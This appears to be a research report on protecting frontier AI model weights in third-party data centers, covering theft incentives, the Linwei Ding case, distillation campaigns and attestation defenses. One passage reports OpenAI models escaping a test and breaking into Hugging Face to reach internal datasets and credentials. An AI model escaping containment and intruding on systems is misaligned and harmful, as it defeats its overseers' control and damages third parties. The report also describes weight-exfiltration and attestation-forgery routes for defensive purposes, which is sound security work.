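| 10% of the value depends on the best model | 1% | 10% |
| 60% of the value depends on it | 6% | 60% |
| Theft raises the chance by only 2 points | 0.6% | 6% |
| 3% chance of getting caught | 3% | 100% |
| 30% chance of getting caught | 3% | 10% |
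| 50% chance of getting caught | 3% | 6% |

If the chance of getting caught is below 3 percent, theft pays even if exposure would destroy the company. The figures in the table apply if the company keeps the benefit after getting caught. If it doesn't, the 30 percent in the first row falls to 27 percent.

Ten points is probably too high for the companies Habryka had in mind. All three train their own models, and Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 under the two companies' October 2025 agreement. A company also couldn't openly sell a stolen copy of Claude, so it would have to study the copy or use it to train something else before the copy went out of date.

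The damage from exposure is harder to judge. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value within days of the emissions scandal in September 2015, slightly more than the 30 percent in Habryka's example. Uber lost much less after it bought a startup from Anthony Levandowski, who had taken thousands of confidential files when he left Google's self-driving car project. It settled the resulting lawsuit in 2018 for 0.34 percent of its shares. But Uber denied using the secrets, and it wasn't accused of stealing from its own customer. Amazon would also have much more to lose, because AWS earns more than half of its operating profit. Habryka thought a company could limit the damage by blaming individuals.

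### Hodak's reply

Max Hodak, who had warned that executives would go to prison, rejected the whole approach. He told Habryka that such a theft is "not some business EV [expected value] calculation." He put the chance that Microsoft has an espionage team attacking its own American customers at about zero. That doesn't contradict Habryka's 50 percent estimate, which was for a team *capable* of the work, whatever it normally does.

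The theft Habryka describes looks less worthwhile for an executive than for the company. An executive with $100 million in company shares would gain $3 million on average and face a 10 percent chance of getting caught, and few people that rich would risk prison for a 3 percent gain.

But the risk of prison didn't stop Volkswagen's managers, one of whom, Oliver Schmidt, received a seven-year sentence in the United States. Habryka thought executives sometimes commit felonies under enough pressure. Hodak is probably right that no board would work through a formula like the one above. The stakes still matter, because managers who fear for their company's survival are under more pressure than those who only want a higher share price.

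### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, already had access to the secrets he stole. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips, the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. The department doesn't mention model weights. Ding was founding an AI company in China at the time and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

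In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that he knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anyone.

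In the August ruling, the judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. Ding still copied files for about a year. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that an intern used Ding's badge several times while Ding was in China, to make it look as if he was working from his office. Door records could similarly mislead an operator that relies on them to establish who was near a server.

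In September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day. Each count carried up to ten years, but the standard range was only zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. This weakens Hodak's argument a little, although federal guidelines recommend longer sentences for larger losses, and the theft of a frontier model could count as a very large loss. Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

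An employee who can already read the weights doesn't need an interposer, a stolen attestation key or control of the host's software. In *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, a lawyer's analysis of the case, McConnell (2026) points out that authorized access can go unnoticed for months. He describes criminal groups that approach dissatisfied or recently dismissed workers on LinkedIn and offer them money. The developer does have one advantage over a data center's customer, because it can monitor its own employees and decide who gets access.

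A rival may not need the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some valuable research ideas fit into a brief conversation or a few lines of code. A rival can also hire the people who have those ideas, which is legal as long as they bring no files or trade secrets with them. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million.

### Copying a model through its outputs

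Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. Many developers do this legitimately with their own models. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers Anthropic's account of seven unauthorized campaigns since February 2026. In one, operators affiliated with Alibaba had 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. The labs generally used resellers that opened thousands of accounts under false identities, often with fake or stolen credit cards.

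For comparison, Anthropic reported in February that Chinese labs had conducted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) the core of these companies' AI strategy. That may be an exaggeration, since American companies and officials have an interest in attributing Chinese progress to copying. But the campaigns are good evidence that rivals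 who want a model's capabilities choose distillation as their route.

Distillation produces an imitation, which may do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere. In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that such models "appear" to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A stolen copy would have all the original model's abilities, including those the developer blocks for ordinary users.

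A cheaper route also changes Habryka's example. If distillation alone would give a company six of the ten points, stealing the weights would add only four. The expected gain would fall to 1.2 percent of the company's value, and theft would no longer be worthwhile if exposure cost more than 12 percent of that value.

### Breaking in over a network

Remote hackers can work from a country that won't extradite them and try many targets at once. AI is making their work faster. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and within hours broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* quotes unnamed people who said even a talented hacker would typically need a couple of weeks to do the same. The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* reports that the models reached internal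 datasets and credentials, but that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

Hackers also got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. According to the New York Times, they took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology but didn't reach the systems where it builds its models.

A remote thief has to send the weights out without anyone noticing the traffic. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers can make this easier by compressing the weights first.

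### Model weights that have leaked

There is no publicly confirmed theft of a leading developer's most capable model by any route. A developer might not notice or announce such a theft, so this is only moderate evidence that none has happened.

The weights of several lesser models have leaked. In October 2022, hackers broke into NovelAI, a small company, and its image generator soon appeared on file-sharing networks. In March 2023, about a week after Meta started giving its LLaMA model to approved researchers, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. The first leak started with a remote break-in, and the other two apparently with people who had legitimate copies. None required physical tampering with a server, although these models were much less closely guarded than a frontier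 model is now.

### A rival, a criminal group and a state

The table compares the routes for three kinds of attacker.

| Route | Rival company | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a server | Realistic mainly for a company that hosts the model | Needs rare skills and inside help | Feasible, and easiest on its own territory |
| Remote intrusion | A serious crime with a risk of exposure | The usual method | Routine and easy to deny |
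| Recruiting the developer's staff | Can hire them legally | Bribes or blackmail | Bribes, loyalty or pressure on relatives |
| Copying through outputs | Cheap, with little legal risk for a foreign company | Little profit | Useful through its own companies |
| Legal demand | Only in a lawsuit, under court restrictions | Not available | Strong at home, weak abroad |

**A rival company** would probably start with distillation and hiring. If it also hosts the model and the developer doesn't use a trusted execution environment, it can usually copy the weights with software, without an interposer.

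**A criminal group** wants money, which is hard to make from stolen model weights. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that thieves wouldn't profit from selling public access to a stolen model, because they lack the developer's chips and economies of scale. They could demand a ransom or look for a buyer, but customer data can also be used for extortion and is easier to steal. A group that only wants a model without safeguards can download an open one and retrain it. Of the three attackers, a criminal group is the least likely to use an interposer.

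**A state** can use every route and combine them. If it wants to use or study a foreign model secretly, it would probably try hacking and recruitment first, because neither requires anyone to enter a guarded building. RAND's experts disagreed more about the feasibility of physical attacks than about that of hacking, so their estimates don't settle which a state would try first. The NSA's own account of intercepting hardware to get into networks that were otherwise hard to enter is more informative, and suggests that a capable agency turns to physical access when easier methods fail. If the servers are on the state's own territory, ordering the operator to provide access may be the easiest route.

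### What would make tampering more attractive

The order would change if developers protected their networks much better than their hosts protected the hardware. Limits on outgoing traffic, for example, slow down only a remote thief. AI could make the physical route more or less attractive. If it helps developers find and fix most of their software flaws, hackers will have to look for another way in. If it helps hackers more, they will have less reason to send anyone into a building, and attackers who still use an interposer will find it easier to take over the software it depends on.

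Better protection against a host's administrators would likewise mean that a dishonest host would have to consider physical attacks like TEE.fail. The physical route therefore matters most for developers with the best software security.

Developers may also get better at stopping distillation. They already hide much of their models' reasoning, though *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes an OpenAI flaw that let researchers move reasoning from one model to another. Outsiders can't distill a model that the developer keeps to itself, because they have no outputs to copy. Such a model may well be the developer's best, which would make its weights more tempting to steal.

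More capable AI would give every attacker more to gain, and even Karnofsky's doubts about executives applied only until AI became more capable. If a company's survival came to depend on having the best model, s in Habryka's example would approach 100 percent. Theft would then be profitable even with a 30 percent chance of getting caught, unless exposure cost more than a third of the company's value.

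## What developers can require before placing weights in another company's building

A developer can decide which weights its host receives and which checks a server must pass before decrypting them, though it can't control how much the host would gain from a stolen model. The developer should settle these conditions before signing the hosting contract, because it loses most of its leverage once its customers depend on the site.

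### Which models may leave

A developer's best model is safest at a site the developer runs itself or in a purpose-built facility of the kind RAND proposes. This matters most for an unreleased model, because rivals can't distill it.

Deciding where to place a released model is harder because the developer wants to sell it everywhere. The developer can reduce the harm from a theft by waiting before sending the weights to riskier sites. If a model loses half its value every six months, a copy stolen a year after release is worth a quarter as much as one stolen on the first day. The developer can also send those sites a smaller model. Either way, customers there get a weaker product, and some will buy from a competitor instead.

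A developer's decision about where to place weights has to cover every copy, because keeping a model out of one country achieves little if a cloud company may move it there to balance the load. The contract should therefore name the buildings, not just the cloud region, and require the developer's consent before the weights move.

### Countries and operators

Developers can require that someone at the site be able to refuse or contest an improper government order. A British operator can at least ask for a review of a notice, but at a G42 building in the UAE, the same man oversees both the landlord and the security services. A stricter rule would exclude every country whose laws let the state order an operator to tamper with a server. Few developers would accept that rule, because it would exclude Britain and Australia as well as China. A treaty may discourage the host state from openly seizing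 the servers, but it does less to prevent the state from secretly copying the weights.

A developer should ask an operator whether it trains competing models, which other companies send people into the building, and whether one person can hold both the key to a rack and the administrator password.

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), an industry group, says hardware owners have obligations to the people whose software and data they host. These include installing patches promptly, following the chipmaker's specifications on physical security and configuration, and decommissioning hardware securely. Any party may also have to provide evidence that it meets its obligations. These terms are a reasonable minimum for a contract, but they don't specify who may open a server. A developer could base that part of the contract on the conditions for foreign sites in the American rule of January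 2025, which remain useful even though the government has rescinded them.

### A dedicated hall and its staff

In a dedicated hall, guards can question anyone they don't recognize, and the operator can share camera footage without exposing other customers' racks. But an altered part is also more likely to end up in a server that is useful to an attacker. A dedicated hall is still the better choice, because the developer can pay for inspections of new hardware but can't vet the other customers in a shared hall.

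If both people at a repair work for the operator, one executive can give them the same order. A developer should therefore insist that one of its own employees attends. A large site would need about ten such employees. The operator's technician can still do the repair, but the developer's employee must know what the inside of the server should look like.

Neither of them should have the passwords to the servers' management controllers. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the network that connects these controllers as one of the most sensitive in the building, because an intruder who got into it could move across the whole cluster.

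### Door records, repair tickets and cameras

The developer's own software records when a server stops responding, and the operator can't easily hide such an outage. The developer can compare each outage with the repair tickets, door records and camera footage. The developer should withhold the server's key if an outage has no ticket, or if the ticket is for a broken fan and the footage shows someone at the memory slots. Twenty half-hour repairs a day would produce ten hours of footage, which two people could review. The operator should send these records to the developer as it creates them, so that nobody at the site can edit them later.

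Door records can still mislead, as in Linwei Ding's case, and an operator can choose where to point its cameras. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending attestation to a whole data center and combining it with tamper-evident cameras that outside parties could access. That system doesn't exist yet, but a developer could get some of the benefit by owning the cameras in a dedicated hall.

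### What auditors check

Most operators will offer an audit certificate instead of this kind of access. The Foundation for American Innovation examined the most widely used security standards, including ISO 27001, SOC 2 and NIST's SP 800-53, and found that they weren't designed for AI training, although many of their controls remain essential.

For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines whether a company's controls suit its commitments. In the more thorough version, the firm also tests whether those controls worked over several months. An auditor might check that a sample of visitors signed in and had escorts, but wouldn't normally open a server to look for an interposer.

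SP 800-53 comes closer, because it includes a control for inspecting equipment for tampering. But the organization decides which components to inspect and how often. An operator could inspect its firewalls once a year, never look at an AI server's memory slots, and still pass. The standard also has a control against electromagnetic leakage, but NIST leaves it out of the baseline sets of controls it recommends for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

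The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the high-impact baseline and adding requirements for AI. For example, a developer could require the operator in its contract to inspect the memory slots after every repair, with the auditor checking a random sample of servers. The foundation studied only training sites with a single owner and a single tenant, and it expects the problems to multiply at other kinds of site. A shared hall that serves models to customers probably needs more added requirements.

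### What Anthropic asks of a server

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out design principles and security risks for running a model without letting the host read it. Anthropic gives the security of model weights as one of the two main reasons to adopt such a system. The basic requirement is that data is readable only inside servers whose trustworthiness can be verified, so the data center needs hardware that supports this verification, called attestation.

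Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* applies the approach to models that a developer ships to others. It cites Anthropic's paper for the point that attestation must be mutual. This presumably means the developer needs proof before releasing the weights, and the customer needs it before sending data.

The paper came out in June 2025, about four months before TEE.fail showed that an attacker could forge a server's proof. Its approach is still sound, but a developer now also has to establish which machine the proof came from. Anthropic described the technology as something it was researching and building, so the paper isn't evidence that its hosts already work this way.

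Developers' security policies contain little about partner sites. Anthropic hasn't published what it requires of its hosts. After giving his assurance about ASL-3 in the cloud, Clinton added only that "eventually, we will do so for ASL-4+". The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability. If that recommendation were followed fully, the level would apply to any building that holds the weights.

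### Releasing keys only to known machines

A developer can limit what a forged attestation achieves by keeping a list of the machines it has inspected. The procedure would work like this:

1. When a server arrives, the developer's employee opens it, checks the memory slots and has the operator reset the processor's attestation identity. The reset protects against anyone who extracted a key in transit. The employee then records the identifiers of the processor and the GPUs.
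2. Each time the server starts, its TEE creates a temporary pair of keys. It puts the public key into its attestation, along with a random number from the developer's key server, which prevents someone from replaying an old report.
3. The key server checks the signatures and the software. It also checks that the processor and the GPUs are on the list and belong to the same server.
4. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the model's decryption key with the temporary public key. Only the holder of the matching private key, which stays inside the TEE, can read it.
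5. When someone opens the server for a repair, the developer takes it off the list until its own employee has inspected it again.

If each inspection takes ten minutes, the developer would need 200 minutes a day to inspect servers after 20 repairs. Even if it inspected a server after each of the 47 daily interruptions implied by Meta's Llama 3 figures, it would need 470 minutes, just under eight hours, so one person per shift could do the work.

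An operator could still tamper with an approved machine between inspections, but would have to do so in a hall where the developer has an employee and perhaps cameras, rather than in a laboratory elsewhere.

If a developer withdraws approval, it can encrypt its next model with a new key, but an operator that has already stolen the old key can keep a copy of the old encrypted file and decrypt it at any time.

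### Proof of Cloud

An attestation identifies the processor but not the company that has it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that AWS and Azure sign a statement that a machine is theirs, but Google has no equivalent for virtual machines protected by Intel's or AMD's TEEs. Someone could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get an attestation that looks the same as one from a Google data center. Google was reportedly working on a fix in 2026.

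Rezabek and colleagues fill this gap with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the motherboard. As the server starts, the TPM records a fingerprint of each piece of software. Their design assumes that the cloud company has issued a certificate for the TPM's permanent key, which identifies the machine as one of its own. In the strongest version, the customer rents the whole physical server, and the link works as follows:

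1. The server starts, and Intel's measured-launch feature stores fingerprints of the hypervisor and related software in the TPM.
2. A virtual TPM, a software version that serves the protected virtual machine, creates a signing key. This key works only while the fingerprints match the approved software. The physical TPM signs a statement about the key, which links it to the cloud company's certificate.
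3. The protected virtual machine puts a hash (a short digest) of the public half of that key into its Intel attestation.
4. The customer sends a random number and receives the Intel attestation and the TPM's report. It checks both chains of certificates, confirms that the hash matches, and compares the software fingerprints in the two reports.

Suppose an attacker runs the virtual machine at home and forwards the customer's requests to a genuine TPM in the cloud. The cloud TPM's key won't match the hash in the attestation from the attacker's machine, so the customer rejects it.

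The security proof assumes that the attacker can't forge hardware signatures. But someone who has used TEE.fail on a server at home can forge the Intel attestation, and could presumably insert the hash of a key from a genuine cloud machine. A developer should therefore also check the processor's identifier against a list. Rezabek and colleagues mention that a cloud company could publish one.

The protocol's prototype runs on Google's physical servers with Intel TDX. AMD's current processors lack a feature the protocol needs. If the cloud company runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM itself, the guarantee is weaker because it depends on the company operating them honestly.

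A separate group, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a register of machines and their locations. So far, it uses only its most basic level of verification, in which people visit a site and confirm that the provider controls the hardware. This would be slow for a site with thousands of servers.

### TEE Anchor and Platform Ownership Endorsement

Sakurai's TEE Anchor, published in September 2026, doesn't need a TPM. An organization reads each processor's permanent identifier and signs a certificate for it. When a server later sends an attestation, the customer checks that the identifier in it matches the certificate. This check works even against a thief with a stolen attestation key, because the key is tied to its original processor. The organization can revoke a machine's certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

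In Sakurai's tests, the additional check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel processors. He cites about 550 milliseconds for a report from a physical TPM. Even that is short enough for a developer to check every server once an hour.

Intel's own version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) propose a standard format for it in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. The owner or a company acting for it signs the statement, so a developer has to decide whose signature to accept. An individual statement cannot be revoked, so it remains valid until it expires. Intel's tool sets expiry at five years by default, though Bronk and colleagues advise shorter periods. If a machine changes owners, they recommend a factory reset, which gives the machine a new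 identity and makes earlier statements useless.

Any hosting company with suitable Intel servers could issue these statements, including smaller ones without their own attestation system. But the tools are at an early stage. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, Benny_Intel announced a first release that only extracts the machines' identifiers. The engineer at Ritual expects operators to wait until Intel puts the statement inside the attestation itself.

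| | Proof of Cloud | TEE Anchor | Platform Ownership Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the machine | The cloud company | Any organization | The owner, or a company that signs for it |
| Processors | Intel so far | Intel, AMD and, in emulation, Arm | Intel |
| Also checks the host's software | Yes | No | No |
| Progress | Prototype | Public prototype | Draft format and early tools |

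All three mechanisms identify who keeps a machine, but none shows that the keeper is honest. Rezabek and colleagues and Sakurai assume the keeper is honest, and Bronk and colleagues write that a statement is only as trustworthy as its signer. An AI developer usually knows who its host is, so these systems mainly protect it from an outsider with a stolen key or an employee who moves the developer's work to a machine elsewhere. They don't protect it from a host that opens its own servers.

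TEE Anchor can give a developer more assurance if the developer, not the host, signs the certificates. Any organization can use TEE Anchor, so a developer could issue a certificate only after its own employee has inspected the server, and revoke the certificate before each repair. The certificate would then record an inspection by the developer instead of a claim by the host.

### Gemini on customers' premises and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

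In April 2025, Google announced that customers could run Gemini in their own buildings on servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's confidential computing protects the customer's prompts from outsiders and Google's model from the customer. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the general problem as one of trust between the model's owner, the infrastructure provider and the data's owner. When the model runs in a customer's building, the customer usually provides the infrastructure and owns the data.

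Blackwell servers of this kind usually have Intel or AMD processors with ordinary memory slots, so TEE.fail is relevant. The customer can also work on the machine for months without interruption. Google offers another version with no connection to the internet or to Google, which suits an army or a spy agency. Google can't check these servers remotely or withdraw their keys, and must therefore rely on the contract and the customer's own security.

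Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple built it to protect users' data from Apple's own staff. The company designed the servers around its own chips and gave administrators no way to log in to a running machine. It also publishes the servers' software for researchers to inspect. Before sending a request, an iPhone checks that the server runs published software and has a valid certificate.

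Apple takes more precautions against altered hardware than other companies have described. It photographs each server's components in high resolution at the factory, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Its staff check the server again when it reaches the data center, while an outside observer monitors the process. The server gets its certificate only after this check. A developer could ask a host for a similar procedure, though Apple has the advantage of controlling the factory orders, the chips and the software.

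Apple's Private Cloud Compute now also runs on Google's cloud. Google Cloud says this version uses its Titan security chip and open-source host software the two companies developed together. Apple can inspect that software, but Google makes the security chip and houses the machines. Apple has therefore accepted some dependence on a competitor to get more capacity.

As *private ai clouds are the future of inference* points out, the same design can protect model weights, because a thief would have to break the protections that guard users' requests. The paper estimates about a 70 percent chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch such a service by mid-2027.

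### One model and three possible buildings

Suppose an American developer released its best commercial model three months ago, and a bank in Singapore wants to use it. The developer could serve the bank from an American cloud company's data center in Virginia, put its own servers in a shared building in Singapore, or install a server at the bank.

| | Cloud in Virginia | Shared building in Singapore | The bank's own building |
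|---|---|---|---|
| Who can open the server | Cloud company's technicians | Developer's staff, and anyone the landlord lets in | Bank's staff |
| Who controls the host's software | Cloud company | Developer | Bank |
| Which state controls the site | United States | Singapore | Singapore |
| Can the developer inspect repairs? | If the contract allows it | Yes | Only by sending someone |
| Can it withhold keys? | Yes | Yes | Only if the server is online |

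The cloud company is the most capable potential thief, because it has both kinds of access and may train its own models. But American law protects an American developer's weights better than most foreign laws would, and the developer is probably a large enough customer to negotiate. The developer should ask for dedicated servers, an employee present at every repair, and the right to approve each machine.

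A shared data center is safer than the cloud in one respect, because the landlord has no control over the developer's software. The developer would still have to hire its own technicians and put a tamper alarm on its cage. Even then, the state could order the landlord to open the door, and it could use hackers to take over the servers. The developer should wait until it has a newer model before placing this one's weights in the building.

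The bank has little use for the weights and a reputation to protect, so the risk from this one customer is small. But the developer would probably have to offer other customers the same arrangement. If it put servers in 1,000 buildings and each had a 0.1 percent chance of a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 percent.

It should therefore install only a smaller or older model on customers' premises.

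Virginia is the best choice for this model. The distance adds about a quarter of a second to each reply, which most chatbot users would hardly notice. If Singapore's regulators required the bank to keep its data in the country, the developer could offer the previous model from the shared building. A developer that feared its cloud company more than a foreign state might instead serve the bank from a data hall in the United States where it owns the servers and employs the technicians.
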